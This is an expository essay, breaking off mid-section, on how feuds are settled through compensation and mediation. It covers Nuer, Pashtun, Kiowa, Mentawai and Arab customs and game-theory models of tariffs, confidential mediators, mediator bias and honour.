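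A family also cannot pay what it does not have, however much it fears a feud. In Pinyudo, a camp in Ethiopia for refugees from what was then southern Sudan, people paid compensation for broken teeth but not for deaths, partly because nobody could raise enough cattle. Paying by instalments helps a poor family, but only if the other side believes the later instalments will come. Suppose the killer's kin in the example offer 20 cattle now and 20 later, and the dead man's kin expect to receive only half of the second 20. To them the offer is worth 30 cattle, the least they would accept, so they would refuse it if they had any more doubt.

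Deductions from the payment also narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. Ngeprial describes how families in Greater Akobo divide a payment of 51 cattle. Five go to a local authority, the *kuar muon* slaughters one and keeps another, and the dead man's family and clan receive 44. The two sides can therefore agree only if the most one would give is at least seven cattle more than the least the other would take. In the neighbours' case they can still agree on this payment, because one side would give up to 60 cattle and the other would accept as few as 30.

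### Why a known price helps

A wide range of acceptable payments makes a deal possible, but it also gives the parties more to fight over. The killer's kin would like to pay 30 and the dead man's kin would like to receive 60. If each side thinks the other will give way, both may hold out until the truce expires, even though both would have accepted almost any amount in between.

Ginsburg describes such situations with a game called Hawk-Dove. Two people want the same thing, and each can insist on having it (Hawk) or back down (Dove). Each would most like to insist while the other backs down, but if both insist they fight, which is the worst outcome for both. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which the first person backs down and one in which the second does. Anything that leads both people to expect the same one can settle the matter without force.

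Ginsburg argues that a jirga's ruling works this way. When the elders announce in public that one man is in the right, the loser expects the winner to stand firm. The loser's relatives can also excuse staying at home by saying that the other side will now fight harder. It matters that the announcement is public, because each man then knows that everyone else also knows what the elders decided.

A tariff, a list of customary payments, can do the same for a price. If everybody knows that a life costs forty cattle, a family that demands sixty or offers thirty has to explain why this dead man is worth more or less than anybody else. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point, one that people settle on because each expects the others to. It need not be the fairest number in the range. Evans-Pritchard mentions no haggling over the forty or fifty cattle, but in his account of the talks the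 dead man's kin objected to taking cattle at all.

But a tariff helps only if it falls between the least the bereaved would take and the most the killer's kin would pay, and that range differs from one killing to the next. A single price for every death is easy to remember and hard to dispute, but it will sometimes fall outside the range. Varying the price with facts that both sides can see can help, and the Nuer have always done this to some extent. When a man died years after being wounded, his kin accepted a reduced payment, and the price also depended on whether the dead man was a true Nuer or a Dinka living among them. Ngeprial gives current rates in Greater Akobo of about 100 cattle for an intentional killing, 51 for a death in open fighting between communities and 35 for an accident. Elders choose the number according to common practice. But a finer tariff gives people more to dispute,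 since whether a killing was intentional or accidental now changes the price by 65 cattle.

In Jordan, reconciliation can stall when families do not agree on the blood money, which sometimes reaches US$100,000 for premeditated murder, according to Legal Agenda, a legal research and advocacy organisation based in Beirut. The interior minister, Salameh Hammad, counted 305 unresolved tribal cases and blamed some of the delays on hard-line positions and exaggerated demands, according to The Jordan Times' *Interior minister calls for legal framework to regulate tribal customs*. He was arguing for regulation at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the problem. The Jordan Times also reported that a 2016 law gave the chief Islamic justice, a state official, the authority to set the amount of blood money.

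Even where custom sets a figure, the parties may depart from it. Most disputants in Smith's two Pashtun villages allowed for this by giving their elders full authority. A Bedouin litigant who wins compensation usually gives up most of it, according to *The law of the desert*, a Jerusalem Post review of Bailey's book.

Tariffs may also make violence a little more attractive. Ginsburg suggests that Pashtun men may be quicker to take revenge because they know elders will step in before the killing goes on indefinitely. He thinks better-known rules would still reduce violence overall, since many fights start when both men believe custom is on their side. He proposes teaching people to read so that villages can record what their jirgas decide. Both effects are plausible, but his evidence is a handful of cases and a general impression that Pashtun areas are violent, which is too little to show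 which effect is larger.

### Testing what the payment is for

The bargaining model treats compensation as a way of avoiding a feud. Many researchers instead see it as a punishment that enforces the group's rules, and they think people who were not harmed help to impose it because punishing cheats benefits everyone. Fitouchi and Singh propose that penalties exist mainly to repair the relationship between the offender and the victim, so that the two can keep cooperating.

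They derived seven predictions and checked them against records from three societies. If their idea is right, outsiders should mostly make peace and seldom punish. Offenders should more often compensate victims than simply suffer harm, and the amount should match the injury. Payments should matter less, and penalties should be lighter, between close relatives, who have other reasons to keep helping each other. Cooperation should decline when nobody pays.

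The first set of cases comes from the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains. In 1935 an anthropologist interviewed old people about life before 1875, when the Kiowa were confined to a reservation. Fitouchi and Singh took 97 transgressions from these accounts and analysed 91, nearly half of them adultery or wife-stealing. Outsiders punished the offender in six cases and made a credible threat to do so in two more. They stepped in to stop a fight or urge peace in 34.

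The prediction about compensation failed. Victims received horses or other valuables in 23 cases, about a quarter, while in 42 cases somebody harmed the offender without any gain to the victim, for instance by killing him or destroying his property. Both happened in ten cases. The Kiowa had a procedure for naming a price, though they usually settled matters without it. A religious specialist offered a pipe to the injured man, who swore by smoking it to take no further revenge and could demand compensation that the other side was not allowed to refuse.

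The results from the Mentawai are closer to the theory. Singh collected accounts of 444 transgressions there, of which 302 were reliable and simple enough to analyse. None involved punishment by an outsider, and payment was less likely when both parties belonged to the same clan. In the 42 cases where the researchers could price the victim's loss, larger losses brought larger payments. But the value of the loss explained only about 27 per cent of the variation in payments, so the rule of doubling seems to be a starting point for bargaining. The link between loss and payment does not favour one theory over the other, because, as Fitouchi and Singh acknowledge, people enforcing group rules would also want penalties to fit the offence.

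One Mentawai case fits their theory better than the rival one. A woman visiting another community left a token to announce her visit, as people did at home, but a burial was taking place and her hosts took offence. Her brothers paid compensation. Nobody in their own community thought she had done anything wrong, so they presumably paid to stay on good terms with the other community.

Fitouchi and Singh compared the seven predictions with Evans-Pritchard's and Howell's accounts of the Nuer, without counting cases. Howell lists compensation of forty cattle for homicide and six for adultery, but says people rarely asked for more than one cow for adultery when the two men were close kinsmen. He also found that outsiders cared little whether a killer suffered, unless the feud might draw them in. But the community did agree to kill people suspected of being ghouls or werewolves, usually without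 compensation.

The findings about outsiders are the strongest, since Kiowa and Mentawai outsiders could have punished offenders but rarely did. The evidence for repair is weaker. Some of the Kiowa stories were decades old when the interviewer heard them. The Mentawai sample left out cases with complicated endings, such as a counter-attack followed by an exchange of goods, which probably makes disputes there look more peaceful than they were. The evidence that cooperation collapses without payment consists of Howell's general remarks, a clan's story about its own migration, and a few comments from people who had been underpaid.

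Fear of revenge might explain much of this without any wish to restore a relationship. Nuer from different tribes had reason to fear each other's revenge but had no ties worth saving. They raided and killed one another, and neither side paid for the dead. This suggests that fear alone was not enough to produce compensation. However, the tribes also lacked an accepted procedure for settling a death, and without one even people who wanted to pay would have struggled to make peace.

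## What a mediator can do with private information

In the last section's cattle example, each family knew how much the other would lose in a feud, so both could tell whether there was a payment they would both accept. Real families have to guess. If the killer's kin think the avengers are weaker than they are, they will offer too little and cause a feud that a larger offer would have prevented. The two families could tell each other how strong they are, but a weak family has good reason to claim that it is strong.

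A mediator might help by listening to each side in private. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that this can reduce fighting even if the mediator has no force, no money and no knowledge of her own. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models this idea with two states on the brink of war, though the mathematics doesn't depend on their being states.

### Why the weak claim to be strong

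Two parties want something worth 100. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. Fighting destroys part of the prize. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) later tested this model with half of all parties strong and a fight leaving only 70 of the 100. A strong party gets all 70 when it fights a weak one, and two parties of equal strength get 35 each.

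A weak party always prefers 50 to fighting. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from a fight, halfway between 70 and 35, so it refuses an even split.

Suppose the parties announce their strength and believe each other. Two equals split the prize evenly. A strong party facing a weak one demands 70, because it could win that much by fighting, and the weak party settles for 30, because a fight would leave it with nothing. An honest weak party gets 50 from a weak opponent and 30 from a strong one, an average of 40. A weak party that claims to be strong gets 70 from a weak opponent and 50 from a strong one, an average of 60. So weak parties will lie, and nobody will believe a claim of strength.

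A weak party gains by lying unless claiming to be strong carries some risk. The parties could agree that whenever both claim to be strong, they will draw lots to decide whether to fight, with a four-in-five chance of a fight. A weak party that lies then averages 40, no more than an honest one. In the model, honest direct talks can do no better than this, and one dispute in five overall still ends in a fight.

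### A mediator who keeps secrets

Hörner and colleagues have each party report its strength to the mediator in private. She then proposes a division or gives up. Each party is free to refuse her proposal, and if either does, or if she gives up, they fight. She follows a rule that both parties know beforehand. With the numbers above, the best rule is this:

| What the parties report | What the mediator does |
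|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong party five times in eight, and 50–50 three times in eight |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and otherwise gives up |

If everyone reports honestly and accepts the mediator's proposals, fights happen only between two strong parties, and only half of those pairs fight. One dispute in eight therefore ends in a fight and 87.5 per cent end peacefully, compared with 80 per cent in direct talks.

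This works only if nobody gains by lying to the mediator. A weak party is equally likely to face a weak or a strong opponent. If it admits to being weak, it gets 50 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 30 five times in eight and 50 otherwise, an average of 37.5. Its overall average is therefore 43.75. If it claims to be strong, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it averages 25, because it gets 50 half the time and nothing when the mediator gives up. The overall average is again 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying.

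A strong party also has nothing to gain by posing as weak. It would then do best to reject whatever the mediator proposed and fight, which is worth 52.5, the same as honest reporting.

The parties must also be willing to accept the mediator's proposal. A weak party always is, because fighting would get it at most 35 against another weak party and nothing against a strong one. A strong party that is offered 70 can infer that its opponent is weak, but fighting would also get it only 70.

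A strong party that receives a proposal of 50 has the hardest decision. Its opponent may be another strong party, or a weak one whose weakness the mediator is concealing. The mediator proposes an even split 3/8 of the time when the opponent is weak and 4/8 of the time when it is strong. Strong and weak opponents are equally common, so the chance that this one is weak is 3/7. Fighting would bring the party an average of 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, the same as accepting.

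### Matching an arbitrator who can enforce

The main result of *Mediation and Peace* is that an arbitrator who can enforce her decisions could not prevent more fights than this mediator does. The arbitrator still needs the parties to agree to take part, and strong parties would stay away if she always split the prize evenly. In the example, she does best by awarding 62.5 to a strong party that faces a weak one. The mediator cannot propose 62.5, because the strong party would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. But she can give the strong party the same 62.5 on average by proposing 70 five times in eight and 50 otherwise. Both the mediator and the arbitrator have to let half the pairs of strong parties fight, because otherwise weak parties would claim to be strong.

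The mediator does not always improve on direct talks, however. Let *q* be the proportion of strong parties, *θ* the fraction of the prize that survives a fight, and *p* the share of what survives that a strong party wins from a weak one. Hörner and colleagues sum up the situation in two ratios:

- *λ* = *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds that an opponent is strong
- *γ* = (*pθ* − 1/2)/(1/2 − *θ*/2), what a strong party gains by fighting a weak one instead of splitting evenly, divided by what it loses by fighting another strong one

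In the example *λ* is 1 and *γ* is 20/15, or 4/3. If *λ* is at least *γ*, strong opponents are so common that everybody accepts an even split and nobody needs a mediator. If *λ* is less than *γ*, a mediator does better than simple direct talks when *λ* is more than half of *γ*, or when *γ* is less than 1, which means that war is very destructive. Otherwise direct talks do just as well. With the example's prize and fighting losses, concealment helps only if between 40 and about 57 per cent of parties are strong.

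If only a third of the parties are strong, under the best rule the mediator hides nothing. A weak party that lies is now more likely to meet another weak one and profit from it, so the mediator has to make lying riskier by giving up more often. This lowers the chance of peace to 78 per cent.

Confidentiality matters because it gives a weak party a reason to admit its weakness. In direct talks, a weak party that tells the truth to a strong one always ends up with 30. The mediator sometimes gets it 50, but only because the strong party cannot tell from her proposal whether its opponent is weak. If the rules required her to pass on what each side told her, she would have to give up more often to deter lying. Concealment may also reduce the incentive to arm. According to Casella and colleagues, other theorists have extended the model to include the decision to arm before a dispute, and found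 that mediation with concealment was the only arrangement that did not lead to more arming and eventually more conflict.

In the model, the mediator must give up half the time when both parties say they are strong, even though she knows that both would accept 50. This is hard to do, because a mediator who cares about peace will want to propose 50 anyway. If the parties expect that, a weak party that claims to be strong gets 56.25 on average instead of 43.75, so weak parties go back to lying. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who cannot commit to giving up may be no more effective than direct talks.

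### A laboratory test

Casella and colleagues gave the mediator's job to a computer, which could be trusted to give up when the rule required it. The rule stayed on a screen that everyone could see. The participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College, played in pairs that changed every round, and their earnings depended on the results. In some rounds they used the mediator, and in others the players sent messages directly to each other.

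In the version where half the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent in direct talks. But pairs settled about as often with the computer (55 per cent) as without it (57 per cent), far below the 87.5 per cent possible in the model. When other participants acted as mediators and could propose what they liked, pairs settled 50 per cent of the time.

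Part of the trouble was that many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer gave up more often. But honest strong players also rejected more than a third of the even splits it proposed. In the model, accepting 50 and fighting are worth exactly the same to a strong player only if everyone is honest. If one weak player in ten lies, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 43 to 44 per cent. Fighting is then worth slightly more than 50, so a strong player who cares only about average earnings should refuse every time.

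Honesty from every player would not guarantee peace either. If a strong player expects other strong players to refuse an even split, accepting one matters only against a weak opponent, whom the strong player would rather fight. The players' mistakes also had little effect on their own earnings. About two thirds of the weak players lost no more than 5 per cent of what they could have earned, but their choices led to many more fights.

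A mediator could choose a rule that is less vulnerable to lying by always revealing who reported what. A strong player offered 50 then knows that the opponent also claimed to be strong. Fighting another strong player brings 35, so accepting makes sense even if some players lie. In theory, this rule lowers the chance of peace from 87.5 to 80 per cent. But the experiment gives little reason to expect much from it. When a third of players were strong, the computer's rule hid nothing, yet it did no better than direct talks: 46 per cent of pairs settled, compared with 49 per cent in direct talks.

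Casella and colleagues knew of only one other experiment that tested a mediation rule from game theory, by Blume, Lai and Lim. In that experiment, only one side had private information. Mediation made people more honest and raised their earnings moderately, though by less than was possible in theory.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. By Haig's account, Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Galtieri ignored it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milosevic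 accepted NATO's terms.

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, so he would have wanted Argentina to expect a fight whether or not one was coming. Russia was close to Serbia and had no such motive. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes this reading of the Serbian case, arguing that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and that the invasion threat was not important.

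The same difficulty arises for a mediator who favours neither side and wants only peace. In Kydd's model, one side is content with the present division and the other may be ready to fight over it. The mediator has some information about whether the other side is ready to fight, and can share it with the contented side before that side makes an offer.

In Kydd's example, the contented side holds 60 of the 100 and the other side 40. There is a one-half chance that the other side's costs are low enough for it to fight over this. The mediator's information is right 60 per cent of the time. If the contented side believes its opponent is probably reluctant to fight, its best offer is 50. If it believes the opponent is probably ready to fight, its best offer is about 58.

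Now suppose the mediator knows that the opponent is reluctant to fight. If she tells the contented side the truth, it offers 50 and the chance of a fight is 20 per cent. If she lies and warns that the opponent is ready to fight, the offer rises to 58 and the chance of a fight falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace would always give the warning, so the contented side learns nothing from it.

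A side will believe the mediator advising it only if she cares about its share. According to Kydd's formulas, if a fight would harm her as much as it would harm that side, she must value each unit of its share at least 78 per cent as highly as the side itself does. If she values it more than about 1.4 times as highly, she would lie to stop the side making a concession it ought to make. Kydd adds that mediators within these limits are probably rare, because the people who know the opponent best tend to sympathise with the opponent.

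The statistical evidence on mediator bias is mixed. Kydd cites a study of third-party interventions in which neutral ones were associated with longer conflicts. But Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, examined attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005 and found that balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement. The two findings may be compatible, since a peace effort that includes a friend of each side is balanced as a whole, and each side can hear bad news from someone it trusts. Mediators may also be credible for reasons other than bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democratic governments have more to lose by deceiving the parties, because their press is more likely to find out.

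Kydd also objects to models in which the mediator must sometimes let a fight happen, arguing that a real mediator who has learned enough to prevent a war will not deliberately allow it. Casella and colleagues reply that professional mediators can keep to a policy of walking away because they have reputations to protect. Each side seems right about some mediators. A village elder trying to stop his neighbours killing each other could hardly keep to such a policy, but a computer program can, provided the parties can check that it follows the published rule. Such a program would still only make proposals, whereas the delegate mediators that researchers have tested among AI agents act on the disputants' behalf.

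### When shuttling adds nothing

Kydd assumes the mediator already knows something. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) consider a mediator who knows only what the parties tell her. Each side is unsure how much a war would hurt the other, but everyone knows who is likely to win.

In their example, one country offers another a share of a prize worth 100, and the other either accepts or goes to war. The first country has a 40 per cent chance of winning. War would cost it 10 and the second country either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The second country expects 60 from war before costs, so it would accept 50 if its cost is low and 10 if its cost is high. If the first country offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 30 to it, an average of 60.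 So it offers 10, and half the time there is a war.

Asking the second country about its costs would not help a mediator. If she passed the answer on, a country with high costs would claim low costs to get 50 instead of 10. If she kept it to herself, the first country would know no more than before. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the uncertainty is about the costs of war and either side can refuse a settlement, mediated talks have the same set of possible outcomes as direct talks, whatever the mediator's sympathies and however often she goes back and forth.

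In the proof, two parties do the mediator's work themselves. At the same moment, each announces its costs and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. As long as at least one of them chose its number at random, the result is random too, and neither can control it. They use it to pick the outcome, with the same odds the mediator would have used.

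Hörner and colleagues get a different answer because their parties are unsure about each other's strength. An opponent's strength affects what I can win by fighting, so if I am unsure of it, I may accept an even split. A mediator gains nothing by hiding an opponent's dislike of war from me, because it changes neither my prospects in a war nor the least I will accept.

In Fey and Ramsay's setting, a mediator can help only if she has independent information. Their example is Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, when he shared American intelligence and the results of war games with both governments. They also cite Savun's statistical study of international mediation, which predicted a 1.4 per cent chance of success for mediators with no independent information and 39.7 per cent for those with a great deal. But Savun measured information by diplomatic missions, trade and alliances,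 and a state with all of these probably also has other ways to influence the parties. *Third party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020), which covers peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, also found that diplomatic knowledge of the disputants matters.

### What the leopard-skin chief knew

These models apply to Nuer feuds only if ignorance kept the families from settling. The leopard-skin chief found out in private what cattle the killer's people had before he visited the bereaved. The killer's kin had a reason to plead poverty, but a herd is hard to hide from a man who lives in the district, and the killer was staying in the chief's home. So the chief had some of the independent knowledge that Fey and Ramsay call for.

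But the chief had little else to discover. Custom set the compensation for a killing, and it did not vary with a family's strength as the proposals do in *Mediation and Peace*. Evans-Pritchard does say that a man's ability to get redress depended partly on the strength of his lineage, but neighbours who shared dances and pastures would have known roughly how many fighters a lineage could bring. The chief also knew that the bereaved might accept the cattle even after refusing them for honour's sake, and the bereaved expected him to threaten a curse.

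Nuer settled feuds most easily between neighbours. This suggests that the chief's main contribution was not information, which would have helped most between distant sections, since they knew least about each other. Between distant families there was often no price both would accept, and better information could not have created one. Evans-Pritchard thought such people felt less need to submit to mediation because they had few dealings with each other.

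Kydd's argument fits part of the story. The chief was the killer's host, so the bereaved had some reason to discount what he told them on the killer's behalf. The dead man's distant kin, who spoke in favour of accepting the cattle, were on the family's side. They are unlikely to have told the close kin anything new about the killer's people, but because they and the chief all urged acceptance, the close kin could take the cattle and say they had done so only to honour the chief.

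## Giving way without losing honour

A Nuer family whose kinsman had been killed often wanted cattle as compensation, but did not want its neighbours to think it would take cattle for a dead brother. If the killer's kin had offered forty cows directly, the family would have had to refuse. A leopard-skin chief could bring the same offer and succeed, though usually only after the family had refused several times and he had threatened to curse them.

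### The ox and the raised spear

Evans-Pritchard reconstructed these negotiations from what Nuer told him. The chief came to the dead man's home and asked the family to accept cattle. They usually refused, but the chief did not take this as their real answer, because honour obliged them to be stubborn. He kept arguing, and the close kin had to keep refusing until he had run out of arguments.

The chief might then threaten to leave the homestead and curse the dead man's family. He took an ox, rubbed ashes on its back and told it that if the family insisted on revenge, many of them would die in the attempt and their spears would miss. He raised his spear to kill the animal, which was as far as people wanted him to go. One of the family caught his arm and said, "No! Do not kill your ox. It is finished. We will accept compensation." The close kin then declared that they were taking the cattle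 only to honour the chief, and that they were not ready to accept cattle for their kinsman's life.

Nuer also said that if a family flatly refused to listen, a chief would call on God, kill a short-horned ox and rub the hair off its head, so that members of the lineage would die pursuing their feud.

Evans-Pritchard compared the process to a game in which everybody knows when to be firm and when to yield at the last moment. In his view, the family prompted the chief to threaten them and encouraged him to take the threats as far as possible, because yielding to a greater threat was less dishonourable.

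The family went on asserting its pride after it had accepted the cattle. At the sacrifices the kinsmen told the ghost that they had taken cattle and would use them to marry him a wife, but they promised that one day they would avenge him properly with the spear. They rubbed ashes on the bride and prayed that she would bear a son to do it. Meanwhile the chief was telling them that the feud was over. Whether or not the family meant its promise, anybody listening would have understood that taking cattle had not made them weak.

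### Five elements of a settlement

Evans-Pritchard also listed what made it possible to settle a dispute through a chief. He was writing about lesser quarrels, such as one over a stolen cow, and he named five elements:

1. Both disputants want to settle.
2. The chief is sacred, and mediating is his traditional role.
3. Everyone can speak freely and fully, until nearly all those present agree.
4. A man feels that he can give way to the chief and elders without losing dignity, where he would not have given way to his opponent.
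5. The loser recognises that the other side has a just case.

The elders who talked the matter over came from both sides, so the loser was giving way partly to his own people. If he still refused after all the elders had agreed, the chief might hand him the leopard skin, which amounted to a curse. The man then had to give the chief a gift before the chief would take the skin back.

The list fits a killing less well. Nobody judged who was in the right, so the bereaved did not have to admit that the killer had a case. The fourth element, an honourable way to give way, mattered even more because the family had a duty of vengeance. But it helped only if the first element, a wish to settle, was also present, because a family that wants revenge has no use for an honourable way to make peace.

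### Nanawate

Among the Nuer, the chief drove the cattle to the dead man's home himself, because the killer's relatives would not have dared to go with him. In the Pashtun custom of *nanawate*, by contrast, the offender often goes to the people he has wronged and humbles himself before them.

Most descriptions of the custom explain how it ought to work. Pelevin's *Seeking Protection and Reconciliation* instead collects cases from Pashto writings of the early eighteenth century, above all a chronicle by Afzal Khan, ruler of the Khatak tribe. Afzal wrote about his own quarrels and presents himself as a man others come to for mercy, so his account probably flatters him. But he was not writing to impress foreigners with the nobility of Pashtun custom.

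In 1713 Afzal decided to take revenge on the Radzars, who had robbed and killed Khataks. His remarks suggest he picked them because they were weaker than his other enemies and had no blood ties with the Khataks. The Radzars turned to the Kamalzays, who were related to his family by marriage. Two Kamalzay men, Jalal and Mahabbat, "threw the Radzars at my feet", as Afzal put it. The Radzars swore an oath and asked his forgiveness, first among friends and then in public. Afzal forgave them, but "only for the sake of Jalal and Mahabbat" and because of their public disgrace. He added he would take his revenge on another tribe, the Muhmandzays, and gave each of the Radzars a turban suited to his rank.

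Afzal's excuse is close to the Nuer one, although Pashtuns and Nuer had no contact with each other. But unlike the Nuer family, Afzal had enemies who begged for mercy in front of witnesses, so anyone who heard about it learned that the Radzars were afraid of him. By naming a new target, he also showed that he had not given up revenge altogether.

Pelevin also describes a man who asked for mercy without a mediator. In the late sixteenth century a Khatak chieftain, Malik Akoray, went alone to the governor of Peshawar to confess to the murder of the governor's brother. He said he had come with "knife and shroud", meaning the governor could kill and bury him. The governor spared him and gave him a robe of honour and some money, but then sent troops to raid the Khatak settlements, and many people died on both sides.

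Two centuries later a rebel chieftain went to the Afghan king with a sword in his hand and a shroud over his shoulders. He brought a respected religious man to plead for him, and the king pardoned him and gave him gifts. The mediator may explain why this appeal succeeded, but a king can also forgive a rebellion more easily than a governor can forgive his brother's murder.

The injured side was also under pressure to settle, because a man could damage his standing by rejecting an appeal brought by respected elders, men of religion or women. Even so, *nanawate* required someone to admit guilt. In 1724 Afzal offered to accept an appeal from a group of Khatak religious leaders if the great scholars of Peshawar would bring it. His opponents had publicly declared that they were the injured party, so the offer had little chance.

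Asking could also harm a family's reputation. A young man from Nangarhar, whose grandfather used *nanawate* after a gunfight over land, said that it need not. The Khatak nobles thought otherwise and avoided it where they could, because it meant admitting both guilt and the need for help.

### Delegations and reduced awards

Among Arabs in the Galilee, in northern Israel, the killer's side also sends others to plead for it. According to Lang (2002), in *Sulha Peacemaking and the Politics of Persuasion*, people there consider it honourable to avenge a close relative and dishonourable not to, yet the vast majority of killings do not lead to a second one. Most injured families eventually agree to reconcile through a *jaha*, a delegation of notables with personal prestige and experience of such cases.

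Some delegations are very large. Zaghayer, a tribal judge interviewed in National Geographic's *The Judge* (2014), first asks the victim's family for a truce of three and a half days so that they can mourn. He then returns with 150 or 200 local men to ask for clemency. A family could easily turn away one go-between, but turning away that many neighbours would insult much of the district. If the family agrees, everyone in the delegation knows how many people it took to persuade them.

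In many Arab and Bedouin settlements, the injured side names a large award, and the same delegation may also ask it to lower the sum step by step. The injured family may give up one part for the sake of God and further parts for the sake of particular guests. The bargaining takes longer in Zaghayer's cases, where the killer's side typically pays an advance of 30,000 to 40,000 Jordanian dinars and the families have a year to agree on the total. He considers a total of 140,000 dinars normal, and the killer's family tries to bring it down.

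A family that is granted a high award and then reduces it gains more respect than if it had asked for the smaller sum from the start, though it receives the same money. The first figure shows everyone how grave the wrong was and how much the family believes it could demand. The family then makes the reduction as a gift to the guests, so nobody can say that the killer's people beat the price down.

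The custom can also easily lose its effect. Once everybody expects an award to be halved, a family that wants 50,000 has to ask for 100,000, and the amount is no longer a good measure of how serious the wrong was. If the family then refuses to lower its demand, it can delay the peace, as Jordan's interior minister complained.

### Why yielding to a third party reveals less

Evans-Pritchard thought that people respected a Nuer's life and property because they knew he was brave and would fight for his rights. If so, a family that backs down risks embarrassment and may also lead others to conclude that they can rob it.

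Suppose thieves are thinking of raiding a family's herd. If the family is timid, it will let the cattle go and the thieves will gain 10, but if it is fierce, it will fight and they will lose 30. The raid is worth trying only if they think the family is more than 75 per cent likely to be timid. Half of all families are timid, so without further information the thieves stay at home.

Now a man from the family dies in a fight, and the family accepts compensation. The thieves' inference about the family depends on who else would have accepted. The percentages below are invented to show how the argument works.

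| How the family accepted | Timid families that would accept | Fierce families that would accept | Chance that this family is timid | Thieves' average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the killer's people | 80% | 10% | 89% | Gain of 5.6 |
| From a respected chief, after long refusal | 90% | 60% | 60% | Loss of 6 |
| From a chief they believe the killer has bribed | 80% | 15% | 84% | Gain of 3.7 |

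Yielding to the chief is safer because fierce families do it too. This also explains why a family has to refuse for so long. If timid families accepted at the first request and fierce ones held out, accepting quickly would show that a family was timid. So timid families have to hold out as well, and every family waits for the raised spear before it accepts.

A bribed mediator is of little use, because fierce families refuse him and only timid ones accept. Pashtuns knew that a man of honour could be bribed. In a poem of 1706 or 1707 that Pelevin discusses, apparently based on real events, two lovers flee to a powerful khan and ask for protection by *nanawate*. The family of the woman's fiancé bribes the khan, who sends her lover off with a cattle drive and hands her over. He explains that only a madman would turn down gold, start a feud and lose his brothers for the sake of honour. The khan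 was protecting the lovers and had not yet begun to mediate, but nobody who knew the story would have trusted his word in a dispute.

The protection also weakens each time a family uses it. In the example, a family that accepts one settlement from a respected chief has a 60 per cent chance of being timid. The chance rises to 69 per cent if it accepts again after a second killing, and to 77 per cent after a third, which is enough to make a raid worthwhile.

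Mediation would also fail if every family accepted as soon as the chief arrived. People could then infer nothing about a particular family from its acceptance, but killers would know that they never had to fear revenge. Since people paid mainly out of fear, the killer's kin would have little reason to hand over forty cattle. This kind of mediation therefore works only if some families sometimes refuse in earnest.

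A man whom nobody thinks weak can give way without a mediator. Hutchinson and Pendle (2015), in *Violence, legitimacy, and prophecy*, describe Gatdeang, a Nuer prophet in what is now South Sudan. Nuer believe that a divinity has entered their prophets, unlike their leopard-skin chiefs. In 2008 armed Dinka youths took two to three thousand cattle, most of them Gatdeang's, from the camp where he kept his herd. His neighbours wanted to raid back, but he forbade it, saying that the raiders would return the cows another day.

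Salva Kiir, then president of the semi-autonomous south and himself a Dinka, visited a few months later. Gatdeang pointed to the starving calves that the raiders had left behind and told him to take them to their mothers. Kiir sent ten policemen to guard him and two army battalions to protect the area. With the example's numbers, if people had given Gatdeang only a 10 per cent chance of being timid, even a direct surrender would have raised that chance to just 47 per cent. An ordinary herder who did the same would probably have lost the calves as well.

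Honour is more than a reputation for fighting. Stewart imagines two late nineteenth-century German aristocrats quarrelling alone in a room, and one calls the other a liar. Nobody else will ever know, so the insulted man's reputation is safe, but his honour still requires him to issue a challenge. Stewart defines honour as a right to the respect due to an equal, which a person either has or has lost entirely. A Sinai Bedouin loses it by abandoning his companions in a fight, but also by breaking a promise made on his honour.

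The signalling argument cannot explain a duel over an insult that nobody heard, but it may explain why people without police came to value this kind of honour so highly, and why the injured side cares who is watching when it gives way. Under Stewart's definition, a man cannot lose only part of his honour, so two families cannot compromise on it as they can on a price. This is another reason to need a mediator, since the terms must leave his honour whole.

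### The chief and the prisoner's dilemma

A 1985 paper in *American Ethnologist* treated the leopard-skin chief as a solution to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is.

Suppose that in a feud the killer's side can pay cattle or refuse, and the victim's side can give up revenge or pursue it. Each family gets 3 if both give way and 1 if both stand firm. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, because the other has either escaped revenge without paying or taken the cattle and still taken revenge. Each family does better by standing firm whatever the other does, so both stand firm and get 1.

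A go-between who only carried promises could not change this, because each family would stand firm even if it were certain the other would give way. The chief has to change what the outcomes are worth to them. Suppose a family loses 2 points of honour by giving way to its rival, but none by giving way to the chief. Each family now gets 5 rather than 4 by giving way if the other does too, and 2 rather than 1 if the other stands firm, so giving way is the better choice in either case.

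So the chief can solve the dilemma if honour was most of what kept the families from settling. If the lost honour had been worth less than 1 point, each side would still have been tempted to cheat after it was restored, and they would have needed guarantors or some other security. Evans-Pritchard suspected that some killers' families promised cattle they did not mean to deliver, which suggests that the temptation was real.

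### Whether the curse was a kind of force

If people believed the chief's curse could kill them, a family that accepted cattle because it feared the curse was coerced, even if it said it did so to honour him.

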